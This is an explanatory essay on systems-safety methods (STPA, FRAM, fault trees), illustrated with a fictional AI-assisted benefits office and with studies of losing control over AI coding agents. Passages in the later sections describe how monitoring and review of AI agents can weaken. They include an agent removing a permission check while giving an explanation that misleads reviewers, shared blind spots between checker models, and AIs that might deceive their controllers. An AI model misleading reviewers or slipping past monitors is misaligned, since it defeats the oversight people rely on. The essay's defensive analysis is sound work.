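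Such trials are expensive because detecting an interaction between two tools takes about four times as many patients as detecting an equally large effect of one tool. The number of groups also doubles with each extra tool, so ten tools would need 1,024. A cheaper test is to put known mistakes into the notes of fictional patients and count how many the other tools and the staff catch. They might catch many. For example, a triage tool that also reads heart rate and blood pressure straight from a monitor could put a patient near the front of the queue even when her note is wrong.

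## Safety as a problem of control

Nobody is going to run a trial with 1,024 groups of clinics, so hospitals need another way to find out which of their tools are dangerous together. Engineers who design aircraft and chemical plants have a similar problem and try to find such dangers on paper before anyone switches the equipment on. Most of their methods are at least 50 years old and examine how each part might fail. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks this approach misses many modern accidents. She developed the accident model STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and an analysis method based on it, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis).

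### The parts of STAMP

Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), treats safety as keeping a system within limits, which she calls *safety constraints*. In a chemical plant, one constraint might be that reactor pressure must never exceed a certain level. A *controller* has the job of enforcing the constraint, and can be a person, a computer program or a management team. Controllers change the system through *control actions*, such as opening a valve, and receive *feedback*, such as a pressure reading. The feedback shapes the controller's *process model*, its picture of the state of the system.

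A *control structure* is a map of who or what controls what, by which actions and with what feedback. It usually has several levels. For example, an operator controls a machine, a manager controls the operator's training and hours, and a regulator controls what the manager may do.

A controller with a wrong process model can cause an accident while acting sensibly. A driver who crosses from Northern Ireland into the Republic of Ireland may see a speed limit of 100 and not realise that it is in kilometres per hour. If the driver then goes at 100 miles an hour, the car will be about 60% over the limit while the driver believes it is within it. The brakes and speedometer work, and the driver is trying to obey the law.

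For this reason, Leveson judges risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints. A very reliable speedometer would not have helped the driver.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, describe how rental cars one day brought Washington state's ferries to a standstill. To stop thieves from towing its cars, the rental company had fitted them with a device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry also move with their engines off. When the ferries docked, nobody could drive the rental cars away, even though the device and the ferries had both worked as intended.

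A more serious example is the 2014 explosion of a reactor at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the reactor after maintenance and had to warm it with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the plant's catalyst pellets and produced gas. Meanwhile, too much liquid collected in a connected vessel, so an automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves to control, and the reactor exploded.

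According to Leveson, the protection system and the relief valves worked as designed. The operators made things worse by turning up the heat, but they thought the reactor was warming too slowly, and their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They also expected pressure to fluctuate during a restart, and everyone believed ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst.

Leveson counts design flaws among the causes, so she would largely agree that a badly designed protection system is faulty, whatever its specification. She argues that engineers who looked only for parts that might break would not have found this flaw, and that a more reliable valve would have trapped the gas more reliably.

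### How control weakens

The belief about ethylbenzene had once been correct. Tests had shown that it did not react with the original catalyst, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Similar reactions had occurred at other Shell plants, where special conditions prevented an explosion. Shell had procedures for managing such changes but did not follow them effectively.

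Leveson writes in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019) that systems tend to move towards higher risk over time, and cites Jens Rasmussen's work on drift. STAMP makes that idea easier to apply because an investigator can check each part of the control structure for changes. A controller may have left, a control action may no longer work, or the feedback may describe something that matters less than it used to.

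At the benefits office, the constraint that households must get the money they are owed never changed, but each retirement and each new tool weakened the controls that enforced it.

### Losses and hazards

STPA has four steps, and the benefits office can illustrate all of them. First, the analyst lists the losses that the people involved want to prevent. At the office, these could include a household losing its home, a household going without money it needs, or the office paying money it does not owe.

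The analyst then lists the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. One hazard is that the office pays households less than they are legally owed, and another is that it pays them late. Whether an underpaid household then loses its home depends partly on its savings and its landlord, which the office cannot control.

"The drafting system misreads a rule" is one possible cause of underpayment, not a hazard in this sense. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming causes this early because an analyst who begins with one component may overlook problems that start elsewhere. They also suggest combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

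Finally, the analyst turns each hazard into a constraint. The office must pay every household the correct amount. If it underpays a household, it must find and correct the error before the household falls behind with the rent. The office had tested its tools against the first constraint but had given nobody the job of enforcing the second.

### The office's control structure

In the second step, the analyst maps who controls what. A simple version for the benefits office has four controllers.

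| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | The office | Changes the rules | Tribunal rulings |
| Benefits manager | The drafting system | Suspends it or corrects its instructions | Share of drafts sent back by the checking system, monthly summary of complaints |
| Checking system | Drafts | Passes a draft or sends it back | The draft, the claim and the rules |
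| Drafting system | Payments | Sets the amount | The claim and the rules |

Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the map can be enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs or feedback that goes to someone who can't act on it. Both flaws appear here. The manager can suspend the drafting system but never sees a letter from a claimant, while the tribunal judge sees the claimant's case in detail but can correct only that one decision.

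### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could become dangerous. It can do so in four ways: the controller doesn't give the action when it is needed, gives it when it would do harm, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or applies it for too long. The manager's power to suspend the drafting system can go wrong in all four ways.

| Type | Example | Hazard |
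|---|---|---|
| Not given | The manager does not suspend drafting when the drafts misapply a rule | Underpayment |
| Given wrongly | The manager suspends drafting when too few caseworkers remain to decide claims by hand | Late payment |
| Given at the wrong time | The manager suspends drafting five months after the drafts go wrong | Underpayment |
| Stopped too soon | The manager restarts drafting before anyone has tested the correction | Underpayment |
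| Applied too long | The manager waits weeks after a successful test to restart drafting, while claims pile up | Late payment |

The first two rows can both apply on the same day. If the drafts are wrong and the office has lost most of its caseworkers, the manager has to choose between keeping the system running, which underpays some households, and suspending it, which delays payment to many. With a full staff, suspending the system would have been safe and fairly easy. Dependence can therefore make a control action dangerous even though the action hasn't changed.

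The analyst turns each row into a requirement, as with hazards. The second row, for example, would become a requirement that the office keep enough practised caseworkers to decide urgent claims by hand.

### Why the manager does nothing

In the last step, the analyst asks why each unsafe control action might occur. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, sort the reasons into four classes. Applied to a manager who needs to stop the drafting system from misapplying a rule, they might look like this:

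- **The manager has good information but does not act.** Complaints always rise after a rule change, so the manager expects them to fall again.
- **The manager has bad information.** The reports look normal although the drafts are wrong.
- **The manager acts, but the instruction does not get through.** The supplier has to suspend the system, and its support desk is closed until Monday.
- **The instruction gets through but does not solve the problem.** The system stops drafting, but the office goes on paying the wrong amounts it has already approved.

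The flaw that caused most of the harm is in the second class. One of the manager's two sources of feedback on the drafts is the share that the checking system sends back. But that system runs on the same underlying model as the drafting system, so it misreads the amendment in the same way.

Suppose that 1% of drafts are normally wrong and the checking system catches nine in ten of them, so the manager's monthly report shows 0.9% of drafts sent back. The amendment then makes another 5% of drafts wrong. If the system also caught nine in ten of the new errors, it would send back 5.4% of drafts, and the manager would probably notice the sixfold rise. But the system shares the misreading, so the figure stays at 0.9%.

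The other source is the summary of complaints. If the same model writes the summary, it will treat a letter objecting to counting all of someone's earnings as a complaint about a correct decision. Even a different model might file the letter under "disagrees with amount", where it would be lost among the other letters.

In the manager's process model, the drafts are about as accurate as they were in testing. That stopped being true when the law changed, but the manager would have received much the same reports either way, so nothing signaled the problem.

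The simplest remedy is feedback that doesn't pass through the model. After each rule change, an experienced caseworker could work out ten affected claims by hand and compare them with the drafts. A single claim from someone who earns £210 a month would have shown a £200 difference. But this check works only while the office still employs someone who understands the old rule. A new caseworker who had read only the amendment might make the same mistake as the model.

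The flaw in this example is easy to find because the example was built to contain it. A real analyst would not have known that the amendment was coming, but asking how the drafts could be wrong without the manager finding out would still have given them a good reason to ask which model each tool used. This partly answers Charles Perrow's point that such facts stand out only in hindsight, though STPA can't guarantee that the supplier will answer.

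### The same case with older methods

An analyst using *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) takes each part in turn and lists how it could fail and what would follow. The drafting system might get an amount wrong, but the checking system catches most errors. The checking system might miss an error, but few drafts are wrong. The summaries might leave out a complaint, but the claimant can appeal. Each row of the analysis looks tolerable because of a safeguard in another row.

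Leveson criticises the official risk assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter on similar grounds. The assessment rated the loss of external communications as relatively unlikely, and she argues that such assessments rarely consider several losses of this kind at once. Poor communication had already contributed to the 1994 shootdown of two Black Hawks over Iraq.

In a *fault tree*, the analyst starts with the accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. A wrong payment requires both a wrong draft and a missed check. At the normal error rates, and again assuming that the two systems go wrong independently, the tree gives a wrong payment in 0.1% of cases. An analyst who knew about the shared model could add "both systems misread the rule" as a separate cause. If that affected 5% of cases, the total would rise to 5.1%, about 50 times the first estimate.

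A fault tree can show the flaw once someone has thought of it. The advantage of STPA is that it requires the analyst to examine the manager's feedback, where the flaw lies. But a fault tree produces a probability, which is useful when the figures that go into it are good.

### Comparisons on real systems

Leveson and others have compared STPA with older methods on several real systems. Leveson's chapter in *An STPA Primer* (2013) describes a blood gas analyser that its maker had to recall after a serious incident. A team had spent a year on an FMEA of it and found 75 dangerous scenarios, but not the one behind the recall. One person using STPA found 175 in two weeks, and nine of them led to the behaviour that caused the recall.

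The same chapter reports that the Electric Power Research Institute asked experts in several methods to analyse a nuclear plant design. An accident had happened at a plant of that design, but the experts did not know about it, and only the STPA analysis identified it. In another case, two people spent three months applying STPA to the US missile defence system, looking for ways it could launch a missile by mistake. They found so many that deployment was delayed by six months.

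Leveson thinks the best comparison is a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of part of a fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team used *HAZOP*, in which engineers ask what would happen if flows, pressures and other conditions departed from their intended values. The team recommended 436 actions but missed that a valve needed to close when another unit shut down, and this later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team then applied STPA, knowing nothing about the fire and using only information from before the plant opened. This team found the problem with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

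These results are impressive, but they come from the method's own developer. John Thomas, who wrote the handbook with Leveson, also appears to have co-written the fertilizer study. Counting scenarios is a poor way to compare methods, because a hundred of the 175 scenarios could be unimportant. Finding the cause of a known accident is a better test, but researchers chose some of these systems because older methods had already failed on them. A fairer sample would include systems where the older analysis had worked well.

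Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific studies have compared STPA with HAZOP, and that most of the published ones have weaknesses. Many compared HAZOP experts with STPA beginners, which would make STPA look worse than it is. None of the comparisons described here shows that organisations have fewer accidents after adopting STPA. Rae and colleagues made the same complaint about safety methods in general.

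### Google's outages

Google has used STPA on its own software, where "accidents" are mostly outages. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes one from 2021 that closely resembles the failure at the benefits office. Google gives some of its internal services a quota of computing resources, and a program lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less. For one critical service, the program received a usage figure that was far too low, so it calculated a quota well below what the service needed.

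Engineers had foreseen that the program might make a mistake, so it waited several weeks before cutting the quota, to give someone time to step in. But it did not notify anyone of the planned cut, which then caused a significant outage. The program's calculation was correct for the figure it had received. Google had several weeks to prevent the loss, much as the benefits office had five months to limit one, but in both cases the people who could have acted did not know that anything was wrong.

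Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that Google's engineers have since found hundreds of ways its systems could fail, and that each analysis took some weeks of an engineer's time. Thomas and colleagues report that one analysis took 26 hours of engineers' time and found seven critical flaws in a design that Google had already approved. They say the analysis prevented an outage that would have affected every user in a region. There is little reason to doubt that the flaws existed, because the engineers could inspect them. It is harder to know how many of them ordinary testing would have caught before launch.

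Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, adds that developers usually design control actions carefully but spend much less time on feedback. On one map with only four boxes, the team immediately saw that a controller lacked information it needed to make decisions. The benefits office fits this pattern, since it tested its drafts thoroughly but never tested whether its manager would hear about bad ones.

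Google's engineers can also read and change the code on both sides of a connection. The benefits office would instead have to ask its suppliers what their tools run on and persuade them to make any changes.

### Control over systems that contain AI

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use STAMP to classify how people could lose control of systems that contain AI. They look for causes in each part of a simple loop in which people control such a system. They intend the resulting table to prompt people who analyse particular systems. Another researcher has done this kind of analysis for AI coding agents.

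Some of the causes involve an AI that deceives its controllers or pursues goals of its own. Others could easily occur at the benefits office. People may relax a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong, or continue to trust an AI after conditions have changed. They may also see that they need to switch an AI off but be unwilling to because they depend on it. The manager in the earlier example might receive perfect feedback and still leave the drafting system running, because without it the office would stop paying people on time.

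Barrett and colleagues apply their table to a fictional intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in private messages. Human overseers read a sample of the messages the AI has flagged and a sample of those it has not. They need the second sample to find missed threats, which would all be among the unflagged messages. At the benefits office, the equivalent would be for a person to reread some of the drafts that the checking system had passed.

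In a short section on gradual degradation, Barrett and colleagues draw on Leveson to argue that weaknesses can build up long before a loss, and that an organisation that fixes only the triggering event leaves the rest in place. Barry Turner and Rasmussen had made similar arguments. In STAMP's terms, an outdated process model is one such weakness. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and formal procedures for managing change, which can reveal such weaknesses before an accident. They state the problem clearly but offer no new evidence that AI systems degrade in this way or of how quickly they do.

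Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one type of control loop, only while the system was in operation, and did not compare their approach with others. They do not claim that their list of causes is complete, and they leave open whether the approach would work for AI much more capable than people. They also left out management and regulation, as well as harm from interactions between separate systems that contain AI. Those two omissions matter a great deal for the benefits office, where the damage came from several tools acting together and a manager who knew too little about them. An analyst there could use the table for each tool but would still have to work out the connections between the tools.

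### Objections to STPA

Two analysts can draw different maps of the same organisation. If one drew the checking system and the complaints summary as a single box marked "quality control", the shared model would be harder to spot. Even a good map might not show it, because a control structure records who controls what and leaves out most physical details, so two tools that run on the same model appear as separate boxes. The analyst would find the connection only in the fourth step, when asking why the feedback might be wrong.

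Google's experience suggests this is a real difficulty. Holthaus reports that it was very hard to teach people to draw useful maps in a two-day workshop, especially how to choose the right level of detail. Most people who attended a later three-day workshop on the whole method enjoyed it but did not then apply it to their own systems.

Leveson replies that no informal method can guarantee a complete analysis, but a structured one makes people less likely to stop at the first cause they think of. She also describes two one-day workshops in which engineers learned STPA in the morning and found new flaws in their own systems in the afternoon. These reports are compatible with Google's, since a beginner can find one flaw and still miss many others. But an organisation that relies on a beginner's analysis should not assume it has found the worst flaws.

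STPA also produces long lists. A map with ten control actions has 40 combinations of action and type. Each combination has four classes of reason, so the analyst has 160 headings to consider before writing down any causes. The method does not give a probability for any of them, so a manager who can fix only five problems may not know which five to choose.

Leveson's answer is that the probabilities in most risk assessments are guesses anyway, at least for software and human behaviour. She would first rank problems by the losses they could lead to, which STPA records. In place of likelihood, she suggests ranking them by the strength of the available controls, for example on a scale like this:

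1. The design can eliminate the cause.
2. The design can make the cause less common or keep it under control.
3. The design or an operating procedure can detect the cause and limit the harm.
4. Only training and procedures can help.

If the benefits office only told its staff to watch for misread rules, it would be using the weakest kind of control. Having a caseworker recalculate claims after each rule change would be a stronger control, at the third level.

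This is a reasonable way to rank problems when nobody has good data, but it can give a weekly problem the same rank as a once-a-century one. Leveson accepts that she is assuming strong controls indicate low likelihood, but argues that this is better than making up figures. She also accepts that engineers can calculate how safeguards such as backup parts affect hardware failures. The office could do something similar with the errors it counts, such as the share of drafts that testers find wrong, as long as it doesn't apply the figure to rules the tests didn't cover.

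The last objection is that the map goes out of date. A map from the office's first year would have shown experienced caseworkers checking each other's files and someone reading every complaint, which would have been reassuring. Leveson agrees that analysis should continue once a system is in use. She points to "Active STPA", a version of STPA that Diogo Castilho developed to spot changes that raise risk during operation, and she has proposed warning signs based on the assumptions behind a design.

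This only helps if someone notices the change and has time to redo the analysis. Shell already had procedures for managing change when its catalyst changed. The benefits office could review its map whenever a rule changes or an experienced caseworker leaves, since it would know about both. Changes at a supplier are harder to see. Suppose the office replaces its checking system with one that runs on a different model, and a year later the supplier switches, without notice, to the model that writes the drafts. The map would look the same, but the manager's feedback would again pass through the model it was supposed to check.

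## How working safeguards weaken through ordinary use

A map of an organisation's controls can stay accurate while the controls themselves get weaker. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office has to read every draft before it goes out. When the drafting system is new, the caseworker spends five minutes on each draft. A year later, the system produces two and a half times as many drafts, so the caseworker, working the same hours, has two minutes for each. The rule is the same, and the caseworker still reads every draft.

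Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how ordinary variations in several activities at once can combine to cause harm.

### Functions and couplings

Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, describes work as a set of *functions*. A function is anything that people or machines do to get a result, and an analyst describes it using up to six *aspects*. For the caseworker's check, they might be:

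| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | A draft decision |
| Output | The result | An approved or rejected draft |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The claimant's file is complete |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The caseworker's knowledge of the rules |
| Control | What guides it | The office's checklist |
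| Time | When it must happen, or for how long | Before Thursday's payments |

A *coupling* exists when the output of one function is an aspect of another. Hollnagel illustrates this with instant noodles. Opening the lid produces a half-open lid, which is a precondition for pouring in the water. The noodles also have to stand for two or three minutes, so the analyst has to add the function that provides this time, which is reading the instructions. At the benefits office, the same reasoning would lead an analyst to ask who writes the checklist.

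The analyst then considers how each output normally varies. Hollnagel argues that people never have quite enough time or information, so they make approximate adjustments to fit their work to the circumstances. This usually works because other people compensate. Occasionally, though, the variations in several functions combine into a much larger one. Hollnagel calls this *functional resonance*, by analogy with small, well-timed pushes that can make a swing go very high.

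Suppose the benefits office learns of a new rule ten working days before the first payments under it. A policy officer normally takes three to five days to write guidance, a supervisor takes two to four days to update the checklist, and caseworkers take two to three days to recheck the affected drafts. The work takes seven days if everyone is quick and 12 if everyone is slow. In the slow case, the payments go out wrong even though nobody has taken longer than usual. If each step is slow one time in ten, independently of the others, all three will be slow for only one rule change in 1,000. But if summer holidays slow everyone down, all three could be slow most Augusts. People can also make up for each other's delays, for example when a supervisor hears that the guidance is late and clears an afternoon to update the checklist.

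An analyst using STPA could find the same problem by asking what happens if the supervisor updates the checklist too late. The two methods differ mainly in where the analyst starts. An STPA analyst starts with a control action that could be unsafe, while a FRAM analyst starts with people who are all doing their jobs acceptably and asks whether harm could still follow. Hollnagel also wants the analyst to describe work as people actually do it, which may differ from how their managers imagine it.

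To keep a model small, an analyst treats some functions as background and assumes they stay constant. In a model of one day's checking, writing the checklist would be background, and the model would miss any change that takes a year. Hollnagel points out that instructions change over longer periods, and that an analyst who cares about this should study how people write and maintain them.

### An AI company that uses its own agents

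In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used FRAM, STPA and a third method to look for ways an AI company could lose control of the coding agents its developers use. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run code. The company would lose control if staff could no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

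The company is a composite that the researchers based on the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, company reports on particular models and on monitoring, research on controlling AI, and Californian and European law. They assumed it already takes sensible precautions, such as protecting its most sensitive files and restricting what at least some agents can do. Other AI systems monitor the agents' work, and staff read a small share of the sessions. A person normally reviews an agent's code before it joins the company's main codebase, and employees can report concerns.

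With STPA, the researchers found several problems of delay. For example, the shutdown command might work perfectly, but the safety team might use it only after the agent has done the damage, because the decision needed too many approvals or the warning sat in a queue.

Their FRAM model has four functions that vary: a developer gives the agent tasks, the agent writes code, the company reviews the code and adds it to the codebase, and the monitoring system gives each session a risk score. One background function supplies computing power, and another sets policies, such as what agents may access and what triggers an alert. Monitoring happens after a session ends, so a reviewer may approve the code before the risk score arrives.

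### Four patterns

The same background function sets policies for the developers, the agents, the reviewers and the monitoring, so the same pressures can loosen all of them together. Staff grant exceptions so colleagues can keep working, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each choice may be reasonable, but the combined effect can be large. If three independent safeguards each catch 90% of dangerous mistakes, together they let through one in 1,000. If one safeguard slips to 70%, they let through three in 1,000, and if all three do, they let through 27. Anyone who inspected the safeguards separately would see three moderate declines and could easily miss the 27-fold rise in mistakes that get through.

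A model upgrade can suddenly make monitoring out of date. Suppose the old model made its worst mistakes in long sessions, so the monitoring team examines every session of more than two hours. The new model finishes the same work in 20 minutes and makes its worst mistakes in those short sessions. The team now has almost no sessions to examine, which looks like an improvement. Boeing made a similar error when it extended MCAS to low speeds and relied on its analysis of the earlier version. This sudden weakening should be the easiest kind to prevent, because the company knows the date of every upgrade.

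People can also come to judge new AI-written code against earlier AI-written code. Suppose an agent sets a program to keep users logged in for an unsafe 30 days and writes a test that expects this. Other agents read the program and copy the setting. When a developer later writes a program that logs users out after an hour, the test fails, and a reviewer asks why it differs from the others.

In the remaining pattern, the agent's explanation of its own code influences the person reviewing it. An agent might remove a permission check and say that another part of the program already does the same check. The reviewer looks for the other check, finds it and approves the change. Without the explanation, the reviewer might have asked who can reach this part of the program and discovered that some requests never pass through the other check. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this can happen even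 to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. They did not test this, but a company could do so by planting flaws in some changes and withholding the explanation from half of the reviewers. The explanations may help more than they hurt, since reviewers also need to know what the code is for.

All of these patterns can occur without a model having bad intentions. The agent that removes the permission check may just be wrong about the other check. A company could therefore lose control of its codebase even if it trains a model that never deceives anyone.

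FRAM is much less suitable for a model that tries to evade its monitors, because the method assumes that everyone is trying to do the job. It also assumes that machines vary little. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop the second assumption, because a coding agent's work varies about as much as a person's and the agent works far faster.

The patterns overlap with what Carlucci and colleagues found with STPA, although they describe the two sets as different in kind. Their STPA results already included staff who get used to false alarms and staff who stop checking an agent because it has done well so far. One of their starting hazards was that an AI system might influence the criteria people use to evaluate it. FRAM mostly helped them see how these problems connect, especially that one set of policies affects every safeguard.

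### Jobs with nobody's name on them

The third method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), suits systems that an analyst knows only from a description. The analyst checks whether the description assigns each control action to someone and includes the feedback that person needs. Carlucci and colleagues used it on the published policies and the law, which describe monitoring and code review in some detail but contain much less about who sets the rules.

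Four jobs have no named person or team:

- deciding which sensitive systems the AI may access, and updating that policy
- assessing the risk of catastrophe from the company's own use of AI, and summarising it every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model when the company loses confidence in it
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California requires companies to assess these risks and to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The public therefore has a particular interest in who does the assessing and reporting.

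The documents also describe four ways of enforcing rules on agents: access controls, a list of commands that agents may run without asking, automated security tests, and restricted environments for running code. The documents do not assign anyone to keep the underlying rules current. If staff approved one exception a week, the company would have 52 after a year, and the safeguards could loosen together without anyone intending it. Nobody would have the job of reviewing the exceptions as a whole, and code reviewers wouldn't notice the pattern because they see one change at a time.

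Finally, the documents name an executive who can approve temporary use of a model inside the company before a full audit, but Carlucci and colleagues found nobody with a matching power to narrow a model's use. The gap may be smaller than this suggests, because the study's own list of control actions includes the same executive's power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. But the documents clearly don't name who would cut back a model's use after something reduced the company's confidence in it.

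Carlucci and colleagues stress that a company may have people doing all of these jobs without naming them in public. But combining several companies' documents could hide gaps, because a role missing from one company's policy could be described in another's.

### What the patterns rest on

There is no evidence yet that any of the four patterns has occurred. FRAM requires an analyst to observe people at work, but the researchers had only public documents, which mostly describe how companies intend to work. If they had observed the work, they might have found that reviewers ignore the agents' explanations, or that someone already reviews the exceptions every month. The company is a composite, so the results are not accusations against any real company.

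The researchers also used AI to produce many of the candidates. A language model helped find couplings and suggest patterns for the FRAM analysis. For STPA, a model generated about 250 scenarios and a separate instance grouped them into about 30 types. The researchers checked this work, but they were much like a code reviewer who reads the agent's explanation first. They acknowledge that AI can skew which possibilities people consider, and that other analysts would probably have drawn the system differently.

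Carlucci and colleagues dropped one pattern, in which information leaked out through side effects of the agent's work, because the assumed precautions made it unrealistic. They dropped another because it amounted to ordinary software maintenance. The patterns they kept are plausible, and the researchers described them before any accident, which is an advantage over most accounts of drift. A company with the right records could find out whether these patterns are happening, and the researchers suggest what it should measure.

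### The dispute over Safety-II

FRAM belongs to an approach that Hollnagel calls Safety-II. In his account, conventional safety work, or Safety-I, aims for as few things as possible to go wrong, while Safety-II aims for as many as possible to go right. He argues that success and failure both come from people's approximate adjustments, so anyone who wants to understand a failure should first learn how the work normally succeeds.

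Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls Safety-I a straw man and Safety-II "a giant step backward". Hollnagel portrays conventional safety work as mainly a response to accidents, but engineers have spent at least 70 years trying to prevent them. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, adds that hospitals sterilise things before any infection occurs. She also finds "going right" too vague to be useful, since a chemical plant can meet its daily quota and release toxic chemicals on the same day.

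Her most serious objection is that people can learn the wrong lesson from success. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, treated patients hundreds of times before it gave one a massive overdose, partly because of a design flaw. Nobody had a reason to look for the flaw during the earlier treatments. People can also adjust only as far as a system's design allows. The tsunami that hit the Fukushima nuclear plant flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and highly trained operators lost their instruments and the power they needed to act.

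Leveson regards FRAM as a way of describing how a system works, similar to a 1960s diagramming technique, and knows of no procedure for identifying hazards from such a diagram. She also doubts that it can explain mechanical failures, since a brake failure caused by a fluid leak involves no approximate adjustments. This objection applies less to coding agents, whose output changes with the wording of a task and the code around it. She admits that she has no experience with FRAM and says she looked for a published example on a complex real system but found none.

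Hollnagel's guide is older than both papers, but it answers some of this. He writes that FRAM is not just a safety method and that its purpose is to produce a model of how people do something, so he would accept part of Leveson's description. People have also applied FRAM to complex systems. *A Resilience Engineering approach to the evaluation of performance variability*, Macchi's 2010 doctoral thesis, which Hollnagel supervised, developed it for assessing safety in air traffic management. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues, in *Resilience Engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*, describe healthcare teams using it to investigate incidents and improve their work. These examples do not show that FRAM makes anything safer, however. Leveson's complaint about procedure is also largely right, because the guide explains in detail how to describe functions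 but gives much less detail on how to find dangerous combinations of them. Carlucci and colleagues had to rely on their own judgement and an AI's suggestions for that step.

Hollnagel has a better case for studying normal work. An investigator who asked only what went wrong in the antibiotic overdose at UCSF would find that a pharmacist dismissed a warning. To understand why, they would also need to know that the pharmacist got warnings about almost every drug. One of Leveson's own examples supports Hollnagel. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, because similar operations had never required it. This new type of operation did, but nobody had told the nurse, and the staff each thought someone else was responsible. Investigators had to find out how the staff normally handed over a patient, even though Leveson writes that investigators already know how things usually go right.

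Leveson and Hollnagel are closer in practice than they sound. Leveson complains that Hollnagel attacks existing methods for 200 pages and then recommends keeping them alongside Safety-II, and she accepts that people need to vary what they do. They mainly disagree about what keeps a system safe. In her view, as described in Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020), engineers should design safety into the system, and accidents always result from design errors. Hollnagel gives more of the credit to people who adapt when the design doesn't fit the situation.

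FRAM, like STPA, leaves a company to decide which danger to deal with first. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, observes that the literature on both sides of the dispute addresses risk only to a limited degree. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their patterns by likelihood or severity, because doing so would require incident histories and review records that only the companies have.

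## Shared weaknesses and sudden thresholds

Three safeguards that each catch 90% of mistakes are much better than one only if their misses don't overlap much. If they all miss the same mistakes, one in ten still gets through, and the second and third add nothing. This overlap is one reason that many deployments together can be riskier than you would expect from assessing each one separately. Another is that each deployment gives people more work to check, and a team that has coped with every previous increase may not cope with the next.

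### Two checks with the same blind spot

Suppose that two checks each miss a share p of errors. The share that both miss is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

where r is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are unrelated, r is 0 and both checks miss p². If they miss exactly the same errors, r is 1 and both miss p. The largest possible excess over chance is therefore p − p², which equals p(1 − p), and r is the fraction of that excess that occurs. For checks that each miss 10%:

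| Correlation | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Suppose the benefits office's drafting and checking tools each misread one rule change in ten, and the government changes 20 rules a year. If the tools' errors are unrelated, a misreading goes uncaught about once in five years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, this happens about once a year. Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving the tools. If the supplier halves each tool's error rate to 5%, the share of rule changes that both tools misread falls by three quarters when the correlation is 0, but only by about half, from 5.5% to 2.6%, when it is 0.5.

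Even a small correlation can make a good check much less effective. Suppose 1% of drafts are wrong and the checking tool would misjudge 10% of all cases. When the two error rates, a and b, differ, the formula becomes ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)). With a correlation of only 0.1, about 0.4% of drafts are wrong and still pass the check, four times as many as with no correlation. The checking tool therefore misses about 40% of the drafting tool's errors. The office's testers would not have noticed, because they planted their own errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues for this reason that anyone measuring a checker's blind spots should use the drafting system's own errors.

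Adding more checks of the same kind helps little. Reliability engineers often count common-cause failures separately from the rest, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies this "beta-factor" method to AI systems that audit one another. Suppose a shared weakness makes every check miss the same 5% of errors, and each check independently misses 5% of the rest. One check then misses about 10% of all errors, two miss 5.2%, three miss 5.01%, and a hundred would still miss 5%.

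Checks can share a weakness without sharing any parts. In 1986, John Knight and the STAMP developer Nancy Leveson published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program to the same specification without communicating, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Knight and Leveson found that the programs were extremely reliable, but that two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than expected if their failures were independent. Some cases are hard for everyone. A second check is still useful, since missing 5.5% of errors is much better than missing 10%.

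### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The office could buy its checking tool from a different AI company. This helps if the companies' models make different mistakes, but most of the evidence suggests that their mistakes overlap a lot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Switching suppliers may therefore do less to prevent shared mistakes as models improve.

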